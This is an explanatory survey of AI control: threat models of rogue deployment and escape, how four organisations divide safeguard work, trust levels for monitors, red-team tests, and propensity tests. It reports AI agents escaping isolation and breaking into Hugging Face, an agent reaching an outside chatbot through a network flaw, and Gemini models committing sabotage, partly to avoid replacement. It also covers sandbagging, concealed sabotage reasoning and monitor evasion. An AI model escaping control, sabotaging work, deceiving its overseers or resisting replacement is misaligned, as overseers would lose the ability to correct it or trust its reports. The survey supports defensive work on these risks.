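# Areas of Work in AI Control and How They Depend on Each Other

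## What AI control is and what work it takes

AI control is the work of preventing serious harm from an AI system even if that system is trying to cause it. It developed alongside alignment, the older effort to understand and shape models' goals so that they don't try to do things their developers and users wouldn't want. People working on control assume that alignment has failed and study what the model could do, which depends on which files it can reach, who would notice its actions, and how fast anyone could stop it.

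AI control matters mostly because of agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. AI companies use agents heavily in their own work. This is part of internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones. Internal deployment puts agents close to things an outsider would struggle to reach, such as the code that trains the next model or the software that monitors the agents. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for guarding against its own agents. In this plan, control is a second layer of defence behind alignment, limiting the damage a misaligned agent can do without correcting the misalignment.

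### Why plan for a hostile model

The reason to prepare for a hostile model is that, even when developers try to make a model that isn't hostile, it is hard to tell whether they have succeeded. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, gave the fullest early version of this argument. A model that behaves well in every test may be aligned, or it may have hidden aims and have worked out that good behaviour gets it deployed. More good behaviour does not show which it is, and Redwood knew of no technique that reliably did.

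A model's ability to do damage is easier to assess than its intentions. A company can have people look for ways the model could do damage under the planned safeguards, train the model to attempt them, and estimate how often it would succeed. This estimate does not depend on what the model wants. Redwood took the idea from corporate security, where a careful company limits what a bribed employee could do rather than trying to guarantee that nobody on its staff has taken a bribe.

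With control in place, a scheming model causes a catastrophe only if alignment and control both fail. Redwood also counts catching a model in the act as a success, even if the model stays misaligned, because a company with proof of a serious problem is far more likely to shut the model down until it has a fix.

Redwood Research estimates that when a control test implies less than a 1% chance of catastrophe from scheming models, the real chance is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the testers may have missed the best attack or mismeasured what the model can do. Redwood also does not expect control to work on arbitrarily powerful AI, and Phuong and colleagues expect it to become infeasible for vastly superintelligent systems. Both groups hope to use it on models around or moderately above human level, so that those models can safely do alignment research before stronger ones arrive.

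*Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* (Shlegeris, 2023) distinguishes trusted models from untrusted ones. A trusted model is one that developers judge very unlikely to be working against them, usually because it lacks the ability to do so undetected. An untrusted model is capable enough that they cannot rule out deliberate, hidden misbehaviour. A model with good intentions can still be untrusted if it is capable enough to have faked them. The models developers can rely on are therefore the weak ones, and much of control consists of using them, along with a limited supply of human attention, to monitor the strong ones.

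Outside this field, "control" often has a different meaning. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use the word only for operational measures that act before or during a system's use, and they call governance and after-the-fact review "oversight". AI control researchers use "control" for both. Some of their work, such as hiring people to attack a company's own safeguards, is oversight under Manheim and Homewood's definitions. Manheim and Homewood also think it far from clear that anyone can ever control frontier AI robustly.

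### From a research idea to company practice

The idea took shape at Redwood Research in 2023. Shlegeris credited a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, with the original point about smart untrusted and weak trusted models, and said a paper was coming. That paper, *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, studied ways for the weaker models to oversee the stronger ones, and Redwood Research's *AI Control* page presents it as the start of the field. Research agendas followed in 2025. Redwood Research's *An overview of areas of control work*, which Greenblatt wrote that April, split the field into eight areas. Much of it reads as advice to prepare while models were not yet dangerous, by practising the methods and building the test settings that researchers would need later.

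The second annual ControlConf, held over two days in April 2026, drew 200 researchers, engineers and policy people, according to *ControlConf 2026* (2026) by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that hosted the event with Redwood. A year earlier, the field of AI control had consisted of scattered papers, a few blog posts, and dedicated teams at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. At the 2026 conference, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic described control measures running inside their companies. OpenAI was using AI models to monitor the traffic of its internal coding agents, and had seen no scheming but was catching other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic had added a mode to its coding tool in which a model decides whether to allow each action the agent proposes; previously, the user had to approve every command. David Rein of METR, an independent evaluator, had spent three weeks attacking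 part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security with the company's cooperation.

Most keynote speakers agreed that the bulk of the risk lay ahead, so people are building safeguards for conditions that do not exist yet. Aryan Bhatt warned that many current techniques would become obsolete or need major changes if developers could no longer read their models' reasoning.

Google DeepMind published its roadmap two months later. *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026) quoted John Flynn, the company's vice president of security and privacy, as calling the work "pretty far underway", with some of it already in production. This is the company's own description, without specifying which of the roadmap's 15 proposed measures are running.

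### What could go wrong

Phuong and colleagues sort the possible harms into three kinds. Loss of control means that the company can no longer oversee an AI system or apply effective guardrails to it, either for a long time or permanently. A copy of the model might run on somebody else's servers. It might also run on the company's own servers without logging or monitoring, which is known as a rogue internal deployment. In a less obvious version, the safeguards are all switched on and everyone believes they work, but the agents have found a way to make them partly ineffective.

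Sabotage of work means that agents thwart the company's attempts to use them for alignment, safety or security. They could do poor work on purpose, persuade staff that a promising technique is a dead end, or tamper with the training of the next model so that it inherits their aims. Direct harm means that agents do immediate damage to the company or the public, for example by destroying every copy of something irreplaceable, leaking trade secrets, or helping with cyberattacks. The categories overlap. For example, a stolen model counts as both loss of control and direct harm.

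In mid-2026, Phuong and colleagues described these threats as theoretical and knew of no natural case of an AI coherently pursuing such goals. They still considered loss of control and sabotage plausible goals for a misaligned system. Whatever its ultimate goals are, such a system can better achieve them if it can act freely and its developers don't notice and retrain it.

Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* uses three similar clusters and ranks the dangers. Rogue internal deployment comes first, ahead of a model copying itself to the outside world, because an escaped copy would probably have little computing power and better-equipped rivals would outpace it. A copy running without authorization inside the company could use a large share of the company's machines and tamper with any experiment running on them, including those meant to detect it. Redwood acknowledges that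 the feasibility of this is "quite unclear" and wants security experts to look into it. The ranking also assumes a developer willing to stop for about six months to deal with misalignment. For a less willing developer, getting honest work out of the models becomes the top priority, since preventing rogue deployments might be impossible anyway.

One kind of harm can make others more likely. Sabotaged security work makes a break-in easier, and sabotaged alignment research weakens the defence that control is supposed to back up. So alignment and control are not fully independent defences once the models are doing the research for both.

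Failures of all three kinds also differ in how many actions they take. Some take one action or a handful, while others take a great many small ones. Redwood Research's *Reading List* traces the group's writing on the subject back to December 2023. The distinction affects how a company spends its reviewers' time.

A single command could delete the only copies of a model. Redwood Research argues that to prevent this kind of failure, a company sometimes has to hold a suspicious action until someone has reviewed it, and that the review has to be quick because other work is waiting on it. The company also has to pick out the few actions worth holding. Most breaches of a company's basic security rules are failures of this kind.

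Research sabotage usually consists of many small acts that each look innocent. *Low-stakes Control* (Hebbar, 2025) describes agents that make a good safety technique look bad by introducing subtle bugs, or that withhold their best ideas. Blocking any one of these acts would achieve little, so a slower review is acceptable as long as it detects the pattern. Hebbar would combine this review with continued training of the model on safety tasks while it works. Phuong and colleagues worry that a harmful plan could also be spread over many copies of a model, with each copy doing something that looks fine when a reviewer reads it alone.

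A commenter on Redwood's post objected that one poisoned batch of training data could ruin the next model. That would be a catastrophe caused by a single action, yet the company would have plenty of time to find the batch before anyone trains on it. The commenter seems right. Whether an action needs to be blocked immediately depends on the time between the action and the damage, and the number of actions is only a rough guide to that.

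### One coding task, start to finish

Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that the nightly software tests have become slow, and asks an agent to find out why and fix the problem. This is a routine job for an agent, but a surprising number of people have contributed to it before the agent runs its first command.

The engineer wants to use a strong model, but nobody can be sure its motives are good, so the company treats it as untrusted. The company could worry much less if a weaker, trusted model could do the job. One area of control work is deciding which models to trust and testing whether the safeguards would hold if an untrusted model attacked them.

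Somebody also set the agent's permissions. Phuong and colleagues would give the agent its own identity, with permissions separate from the engineer's. Giving it whatever access the engineer has is easier, but Flynn told Kahn that this soon stops working, because one agent may do the work of several job roles in an afternoon, and in an automated process it can be hard to say which human it is working for. This agent needs the test code but not the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want. It would work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a program or agent can reach. All this is security work, and much of it is familiar to anyone who has protected a company against its own staff.

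A monitor is a system, usually an AI model, that reviews an agent's activity and flags what looks wrong. It can read the commands the agent runs and often its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Suppose an agent decides that a large folder of stored results is slowing things down and deletes it, though three other teams were using it. A live monitor could have paused the command before it ran, while one that reads the logs afterwards would flag the deletion only once the folder was gone. Google DeepMind has built both kinds: a prototype that reviewed about one million coding tasks after the fact, and a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent that responds to problems such as accidental data deletion.

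Next, a person reviews the flag. The most likely explanation is a mistake. Kahn reports that most of what DeepMind's monitors flagged had no hostile intent behind it; the agents had misunderstood something or were too eager to finish the task. This is reassuring about the agents, but it makes the reviewer's job harder, because a deliberate act could look like one of these mistakes. If the reviewer is not satisfied, the next step is an audit, which is a closer examination of a model, of flagged actions or of a developer's safeguards, by people or by AI under their direction. Unlike investigators of human staff, auditors can put the same agent back in the same situation inside a sandbox, change one detail at a time, and see whether it deletes the folder again.

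Somebody also has to be able to stop the agent. The company might block the command and have the model propose another, or let a trusted model take that step. It might restore the folder from a backup. In a bad case, it has to end the agent's run and every other job the agent started, which requires knowing what those jobs are. This is incident response, and OpenAI has already had to do a version of it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, added monitoring that covers whole runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

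## How four organisations divide the work

The coding task introduced the jobs in the order they came up. People who fund this work, build the safeguards or judge whether they are good enough need the jobs grouped differently, and four organisations have each published a way to do it. Redwood Research sorts control work by type of activity, and Google DeepMind sorts it by what each safeguard does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts oversight by when it happens, and OpenAI sorts its safeguards by how close a model is to public release.

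*Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on existing cybersecurity and AI frameworks to outline three ways to divide the work and find gaps. A company can list the functions somebody has to perform, assign tasks to the stages of a model's life, or start from the threats. Google DeepMind took the functional approach, while AISI and OpenAI divide the work by time. Redwood's list fits none of the three, because it sorts research projects rather than a particular company's defences.

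### Eight kinds of project

The eight areas in Redwood Research's overview are things somebody could start working on. Greenblatt put them roughly in order of how much investment each should get:

1. Test settings. A setting is a mock job with rules, in which one team plays the untrusted model and tries to cause harm while another team runs the safeguards. Greenblatt calls the shortage of good settings a key bottleneck, and thought that too few of them dealt with sabotaged research.
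2. Model properties. Researchers can measure some abilities on their own, such as how well a model tells a staged situation from a real one, or how much it can work out without writing its reasoning down. The answers help a company decide which models to trust.
3. Single techniques. Some safeguards don't need a full setting. One is the activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states to detect a property such as harmful intent. Another project is to make trusted models better at monitoring.
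4. Experiments on real use. Researchers could give people who already work with a coding agent a version that sometimes tries to plant flaws, and count how often they notice. Somebody would have to remove the flaws before anyone relied on the code.
5. Software infrastructure. These are the programs and security measures that control needs inside an AI company. Writing them may be the easier part, since Greenblatt expects some to take "substantial politicking" before a company adopts them.
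6. Human processes. A company has to settle who reviews suspicious actions, what those reviewers may see, and how a worried employee gets a model shut down. Companies could begin by practising on minor misbehaviour.
7. Conceptual research. Some questions need thought or interviews more than experiments. For example, how hard would it be today for a foreign government to use a large share of an AI company's computers without anybody noticing?
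8. Nearer-term applications. Companies can try the same methods on problems they already have, such as dishonest employees, serious coding mistakes, and agents that follow malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

Greenblatt suggests that "maybe" a third of all control resources should go to test settings, which is nearly three times the eighth that each area would get in an even split. Greenblatt gives no figures for the other seven areas and calls the whole division "imperfect and somewhat arbitrary".

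Greenblatt made this suggestion in the spring of 2025, when the aim was still to prepare and measuring the risk from current models seemed to have little value. The advice was sound then but has become dated. Companies now run agents that have caused real security incidents, so they need the infrastructure ranked fifth sooner than the list implies.

The list is still useful as a guide to funding, because each area is work that a grant could pay for or a new team could take on. The list also gives some idea of who could do the work. Greenblatt thinks human processes are easiest to develop inside AI companies, and is unsure how much of the infrastructure outsiders could prototype. Test settings need much less access, so a university group could build one.

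The list is much less useful for checking whether a company is safe. It splits monitoring among the test settings, model properties, techniques and nearer-term applications instead of giving it its own area. Funders could support all eight areas while a company left most of its agents unmonitored.

AISI also has a funding list, *Our priority research areas*, for its Alignment Project. Its two goals are to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they may attempt to (control) and to design systems that don't attempt them (alignment). AISI arranges the research questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and suggests that readers go straight to their own field. It warns that longer entries aren't necessarily more important, since the detail mostly reflects what AISI and its collaborators have worked on so far.

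This arrangement should help with recruiting, because a specialist who has never heard of AI control can find a familiar problem. However, readers can tell little from a project's discipline about which safeguard it would improve. AISI also refers applicants to lists by others for ideas, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood.

### Noticing an attack and stopping it

Google DeepMind's roadmap starts from two conditions that Phuong and colleagues want the safeguards to meet together at all times. The detection condition is that the company would notice if a model had misaligned intentions or took misaligned actions. The prevention and response condition is that a model the company can detect cannot cause severe sabotage or escape the company's oversight.

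Detection includes monitors that read an agent's activity, tests in simulated environments, checks on proposed changes to the company's code, and honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. Some detections concern a single run and let the company block an action, while others concern a tendency across many runs and might lead the company to replace the model or never deploy it. Phuong and colleagues care about the two kinds combined, so they accept one kind missing a misaligned model if the other catches it.

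Prevention limits which attacks are possible, for example by cutting an agent's permissions or fixing weaknesses in important systems. Response means acting on something the company has detected, by blocking an action, undoing it or shutting the agent down. Phuong and colleagues put prevention and response under one heading because both are meant to keep attacks from succeeding. How much of each a company needs depends on what its models can do, which the roadmap sets out in tiers.

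This division is useful for people who build safeguards because it separates failures that need different repairs. If an agent deletes a folder, either nobody noticed in time or somebody noticed but could not act. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) names three measurements that fit this division. Two of them measure detection. Coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitor examines, and recall is the share of bad actions in that examined activity that the monitor flags. The third is the time the company takes to respond.

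Phuong and colleagues admit that the separation between detection and response is "not perfect", because the choice of response affects what detection must do. A company that wants to block actions before they run, for example, needs a monitor that works live. They also split what many people would call auditing, counting tests for bad tendencies in a model as detection and investigations of a particular incident as response, although the investigators may run very similar tests.

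Sandboxing is also classified inconsistently. In the roadmap, isolating agents is one of the preventive measures that make up control. Shah and Flynn, presenting the same roadmap to a wider public, list sandboxing among the traditional safeguards that control builds on. Engineers can ignore the difference, but it affects any estimate of how much a company spends on control.

The roadmap covers internal deployment, so it leaves out most of the danger from customers who misuse a model. Its lists of measures also don't include outside assessors. A company could conclude that it meets both conditions without anyone else checking.

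### Before, during and after

AISI focuses more narrowly on whether people will still be able to tell what AI systems are doing, and leaves aside most of what would physically stop them. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from May 2026, divides oversight into three stages: auditing a model for worrying tendencies before deployment, monitoring its behaviour during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. It is based on *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts in AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities.

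Dividing the work by these three moments suits someone assessing risk, because the evidence differs at each. An audit can keep a bad model from being used at all, but auditors see only staged or past behaviour. A monitor checks live behaviour and may have only seconds to judge it. Investigators have more time, but the harm may already have happened.

According to AISI, one dispute among experts is whether watching a model's actions and blocking or undoing the bad ones will be enough to prevent harm. If it isn't, developers need stronger evidence before deployment that the model is aligned.

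AISI also divides oversight by four sources of evidence: a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world, and its communication with other AI systems. Taylor and colleagues, summarising the same report, list five. Both lists include behaviour, reasoning and internal states, but Taylor and colleagues add the design of a model's memory and training for honesty, and don't list communication between agents separately. The difference is partly one of presentation, but it also shows that these categories are hard to separate, since training a model to be honest could improve the evidence from several sources at once.

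The two divisions are most useful together. Auditors, monitors and investigators may all read the same chain of thought, so a model whose reasoning became unreadable would weaken oversight at all three moments. An assessor who counted auditing, monitoring and investigation as three independent protections would be too optimistic. This is a current concern because Taylor and colleagues expect the foundations of today's oversight to erode unless developers intervene.

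The sequence of moments doesn't cover what an agent can access. A developer could audit, monitor and investigate diligently while giving every agent unrestricted access to the company's servers. The sequence also ends with investigation, so it has no obvious place for the repair that should follow.

### From training to public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, follows a model through research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported.

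OpenAI uses four layers of protection at every stage: alignment, security measures such as sandboxes, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. It relies most on different layers at different stages, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolation.

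Internal deployment changes the danger greatly because employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal chat, source code and infrastructure. Isolation is less effective here, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, on classifiers that catch dangerous uses, and on monitoring. After public release, the number and variety of users grow quickly, and some of them want to do harm. OpenAI then also depends on investigations after the fact, which can connect suspicious behaviour across several accounts.

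OpenAI gives three reasons for restricting models tightly long before public release. First, research models have not finished the safety training and reviews that released models go through. Second, researchers run them in larger groups than customers do. In one case, 日本時事新聞 reports, 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Third, a training run produces huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

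Dividing the work by stage helps a company decide whether a model should go further. At each review, someone has to judge the model together with the safeguards it will depend on next, and can stop it from advancing. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has publicly acknowledged delaying some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because they did not yet satisfy its safety standards.

But a review between stages only covers models that move between stages. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of this, 日本時事新聞 reports. Stricter tests before public release would not have applied to it, so all the protection for such a model has to come from the research stage.

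The stages also make monitoring, a single safeguard, look like several because it appears in all three. A blind spot in the monitoring software could carry over from one stage to the next. Research into better safeguards has no stage of its own.

OpenAI also divides the work in another way. Seven weeks earlier, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had sorted the work into technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about how risky something is. OpenAI wants documentation of this kind before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Separating what the software does from what the staff have to do makes sense for that purpose, because each needs its own evidence.

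### The four side by side

The rows in this table are the areas of work that the rest of the survey covers. The columns show where each organisation puts them.

| Area of work | Redwood Research, by activity | Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, by function | AISI, by moment | OpenAI, by stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models to trust | Model properties | Detection | Audit before use | Tests before internal deployment, and more before release |
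| Testing for the worst case | Test settings; experiments on real use | Staged attacks that measure both functions | No separate place | Mainly research, where models attack the isolation, and again before release |
| Securing agents | Software infrastructure | Prevention | Left out | Research above all |
| Monitoring | Spread over several areas | Detection | Monitor during use | All three stages |
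| Auditing | Single techniques; human processes | Detection for tests, response for investigations | Before use and afterwards | Outside testing before release, plus a separate programme |
| Responding to incidents | Human processes | Response | Investigate afterwards | A separate heading after the three stages |

All four organisations include ways to judge a model before relying on it, watch it at work, and follow up when it misbehaves. This agreement is encouraging because the lists serve such different purposes, but it is not strong evidence that the field has found the right parts. The groups read one another's work, and Shah and Flynn thank Greenblatt and other researchers from the same circle.

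AISI's division is the only one that omits security, because its moments concern oversight. Only Redwood has separate headings for conceptual research and nearer-term applications. The other three divisions describe safeguards for models in use, so they have no obvious place for half-formed questions. OpenAI is the only one to devote a whole stage to the public, including customers with bad intentions, and the only one with a heading for disclosing incidents. Under its policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements.

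Auditing is the hardest area to place. Redwood Research lists it both as a technique (what works when people examine an AI's actions) and as a human process (who does the examining and what secrets they may see). At OpenAI, much of it falls outside the three stages. Two days before OpenAI published those stages, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

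Monitoring can also provide evidence for auditing, in AISI's sense of the two terms. Before a public release, OpenAI reviews the alerts from internal deployment to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed. A company that gave monitoring and auditing to separate teams would need to make sure that both received the alerts.

Activation probes also fall under two of Redwood's headings. Building a better probe is work on a technique, but studying whether a model could learn to control its internal states well enough to fool the probe is work on model properties. A funder who paid only for the first might get a probe that works well on today's models, with little idea of how long it will keep working.

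An incident on 20 September 2026 shows the practical effect of the choice of headings. An OpenAI agent in a training exercise used a flaw in the settings of the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

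Classified by stage, this is a failure during research. It sounds rather good when classified by moment, because monitoring worked and a thorough investigation followed. Google DeepMind's functions are the most useful classification for an engineer, because they show that prevention failed, detection took minutes, and response took hours. The new barriers deal with prevention. To speed up the response, OpenAI now has software that pauses a job automatically when a model reaches the internet, and a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

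## Deciding which models to trust and testing for the worst case

Barriers, live monitors and systems that can halt a model all cost money and slow people down, so an AI company has to decide which of its models need them. It also has to find out whether they would stop a model that was trying to get past them. The company could start by assessing either its models' apparent goals or their capabilities, and AI control researchers mostly start with capabilities.

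### Why ability comes before motive

An ability test does not depend on knowing a model's motives, and its result is easier to check. If a team tries to get something harmful past the safeguards and succeeds, the safeguards have clearly failed. If a test for bad motives finds nothing, the model may be fine or the test may be bad. To tell which, researchers would have to run the test on models known to have bad motives. They can train such models on purpose, but Phuong and colleagues do not think it is currently practical to stress-test alignment tests this way, because they consider good models of this kind difficult and expensive to make, and a rigorous check would need a variety of them.

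Evidence about a model's motives will probably also get worse as models improve. A more capable model is better at recognising a test and working out what the testers hope to see. Redwood Research therefore expects that it will become harder to verify that a model is trustworthy, and more important to limit the damage it could do if it isn't.

People who disagree about whether or when models will scheme can also agree on the result of an ability test, because they can all check the log to see whether the monitor caught the agent.

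The drawback is that developers plan for an opponent that may never exist. Phuong and colleagues assume that every copy of an untrusted model shares one hostile goal and that the copies do their best to cooperate and avoid oversight, though they don't expect real models to be this hostile or well coordinated. They also acknowledge that their roadmap postpones or leaves out some safeguards that could help in less extreme cases, because it is hard to prove that those safeguards work. This is a loss because most of the misbehaviour companies see today is less extreme.

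### What earns a model trust

If researchers don't consider a model's motives, they decide whether to trust it mainly by checking that it lacks certain abilities, especially the ability to reason without visible text, plan strategically and keep an aim hidden.

A model that can only work through a complicated plan by writing it out is much easier to trust, because someone reading its chain of thought would probably see the plan. Phuong and colleagues would test whether the written reasoning is legible and whether it mentions what drove the model's decision, including when testers push the model to hide its thinking. A good result is evidence that an elaborate scheme would leave traces, but it is weaker evidence about simple decisions. Phuong and colleagues point out that deciding to game oversight may take too little reasoning for the model to need to write it down.

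A hostile model would also need a plan that works reliably, since getting caught once could end its chances. Redwood Research wants to measure how well models think up ways around safeguards, and how much worse they do when they can't reason at length in the open. If a company could show that a model is poor at this, it could treat the model as trusted without learning anything about its goals, because an attempt to cause trouble would probably fail. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues built tests for this type of argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The tests measure how well a model can get around oversight and reason about itself and its circumstances. They argue that a model that fails these tests almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming.

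A model that passes the tests might not want to scheme, so a pass is only a reason for caution. A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on the test tasks can bring out abilities it was holding back, but might also give it new ones. Redwood is looking for ways to bring out hidden abilities without teaching the model anything new, and in 2025 it said the methods for studying sandbagging had many unresolved questions.

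To find out whether a model could keep a goal hidden, researchers can train a copy of it to hide one, then run their usual checks on the copy. If the checks immediately detect the copy's hidden goal but find nothing in the real model, Redwood regards this as substantial evidence that the real model is not scheming. This evidence seems weaker than the other two kinds, because a goal that researchers add may be easier to spot than one that developed over the whole of a model's training.

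This kind of evidence can also go out of date quickly. UK AISI examined cases in which a model continued sabotage after a history that already contained reasoning about it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless in 65% of these cases, compared with 5–8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This difference shows that evidence about how openly one model behaves may not carry over to another from the same company. UK AISI is uncertain about the cause, and because the history already contained the reasoning, the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has hostile aims of its own.

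Phuong and colleagues combine some of this evidence into a four-level scale of how well a model could evade detection:

| Level | What tests show about the model | What could watch it |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Its reasoning is readable, and it seldom mentions being tested or watched | A trusted model that reads its reasoning |
| D2 | Its reasoning is readable, but it often mentions being tested or watched | The same, made robust against manipulation |
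| D3 | Its reasoning is no longer a reliable guide, but trusted monitors still catch enough | A trusted model that reads its actions |
| D4 | Its reasoning is no longer a reliable guide, and trusted monitors miss too much | Another untrusted model, or tools that read its internal states |

They currently count a monitor as trusted if it is at D2 or lower and its chain of thought rarely includes reasoning about letting suspicious behaviour pass. This rule is less strict than using only weak models, since a company's newest model could qualify if its reasoning stayed readable and rarely turned to collusion. The rule has no numerical thresholds yet because the underlying tests change so often. Two careful teams could therefore reach different answers about the same model.

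Whether a model is at D3 or D4 also depends on how good the available trusted monitors are, not just on the model itself. If somebody built a better monitor, a model could move from D4 back to D3 without changing.

### Why the line moves

A model's abilities are largely fixed once its training ends, so a model that deserves trust today will mostly continue to deserve it. But newer models will surpass it. In April 2025, Greenblatt thought it plausible that the models of the time were about as smart as models would get before developers had to stop trusting them. If so, companies have added few models to their trusted set since then, while the models that need watching have become much more capable.

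Redwood's suggested remedy is to make trusted models much better at specific control tasks, such as monitoring, without making them better at everything. A company could also move more slowly to the most capable models. Phuong and colleagues say that if models' reasoning stops being readable, equivalent security might become expensive enough to justify delaying the move to D3 models.

The line can also move for less visible reasons. A company might learn that it underestimated an old model when someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities. It might also give a model new tools or a longer memory. A trust decision therefore needs a date and a description of the conditions under which it holds.

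### What a worst-case test measures

Even if a company sorts its models perfectly, it still has to know whether its safeguards would contain the untrusted ones. It can check this with worst-case tests, which use mock jobs of the kind Redwood calls settings. A red team, playing the attacker, tells a stand-in for the hostile model to cause a specified harm while it works, and the company counts how often the stand-in succeeds.

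The test measures safety, which is how reliably the safeguards prevent the harm, and usefulness, which is how much of the ordinary work still gets done compared with what the model would achieve without restrictions. Neither measurement means much alone, because a company can make any model safe by refusing to run it. Phuong and colleagues think companies could in principle control even extremely capable models by running them in a data centre with no outside connection, but this would drastically limit the models' usefulness.

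So the result is a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Testers can measure how much safety the safeguards provide with no loss of usefulness, or how much they provide when a large loss is allowed. A company racing its rivals will be much more interested in the first measurement. The loss of usefulness can include delays, extra computing and tasks the model can no longer do well.

*SHADE-Arena*, a set of test environments from 2025, illustrates the safety half. Each environment contains a harmless main task and a harmful side task, and the agent succeeds only if it completes both without a monitoring model detecting the side task. The best two agents scored 27% and 15% when Claude 3.6 Sonnet was the monitor. Those agents are long obsolete, and they could have scored much higher or lower with a different monitor.

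For models that could cause severe harm, Phuong and colleagues want the combined safeguards to block more than 99% of the most serious attacks. They also want a red team with a small budget to fail to find any setting and strategy that defeats the safeguards. This second condition may matter more, because the percentage depends on which attacks are included, and blocking 95% of attacks from a very good opponent is more reassuring than blocking 99% from a weak one.

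### How strong the opponent should be

The opponents in current tests are probably too weak. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on improving weaker monitors, reviews several recent results that suggest this. Measured safety falls substantially when the simulated opponent makes better strategic choices, and monitors become less accurate when more harmless activity surrounds a dangerous action. Red teams also rely on today's models, which can only produce the attacks they can come up with, so these tests probably underestimate what a future model would try.

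Redwood mentions that testers can strengthen the opponent by giving it more knowledge of the safeguards, more computing power, better coordination between copies, or training in how to avoid detection. But a red team that trains its model hard on deception may end up with one far more deceptive than the model the company runs. The company would then pay for safeguards it doesn't need, or give up on a model it could have used safely.

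Greenblatt proposed having people play the untrusted model. In 2025 this was partly a way to study tasks too difficult for existing AI, with the best available models in the trusted role. Greenblatt hoped it would also help with a long-running disagreement in the field about whether a company could get useful research out of workers who secretly wanted it to fail. Nobody had good evidence about how that would go.

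Phuong and colleagues accept human opponents for some tests, as long as the humans are at least as good at attacking as the model they represent. This condition will become harder to meet. Once models plan better than any available red team, testers will have to use the strongest models as opponents or extrapolate from weaker ones, and either way they will again have to ask whether they can trust the models. A hostile model helping with the test could hold back its best ideas. Redwood is slightly too optimistic in suggesting that ability tests avoid the problem of motives, because a model's motives can affect how much ability it shows.

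### What models do without being told to misbehave

Worst-case tests measure what would happen if a model tried to misbehave, but not how likely it is to try. To measure its propensity, meaning its tendency to misbehave, researchers give the model an ordinary job in a realistic-looking situation and see what it does.

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) describes one of the more careful tests of this kind, run at Google DeepMind. The test placed Gemini models in 17 simulated agent jobs that gave them some incentive to commit sabotage. An AI auditor generated the environment's responses to whatever the model did. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post that presents the work, divides the jobs into two groups. In some, a misaligned AI would have a reason to protect itself or gain power. In others, sabotage could help the model finish a legitimate task in a way the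 user would not want.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs when a neutral auditor simulated the setting and watched, and in up to 8% when the auditor actively tried to bring out bad behaviour. Older auditing tools often take the active approach, sometimes even starting the model's reply with misaligned reasoning. That may help find weak points, but it makes it hard to tell what the model would have done by itself.

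Lindner and colleagues attribute many of the failures to overeagerness. Some Gemini models noticed that a scenario was fictional and played the misaligned AI that the story seemed to call for. Others pursued the goal they had been given and ignored limits that a sensible employee would have understood without being told.

To find out what caused a particular failure, another AI agent rebuilt the scenario so that every run began the same way, then changed one detail at a time. In one case, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. Gemini committed sabotage in 6.2% of runs, but the rate fell to 0.2% when the investigating agent removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights.

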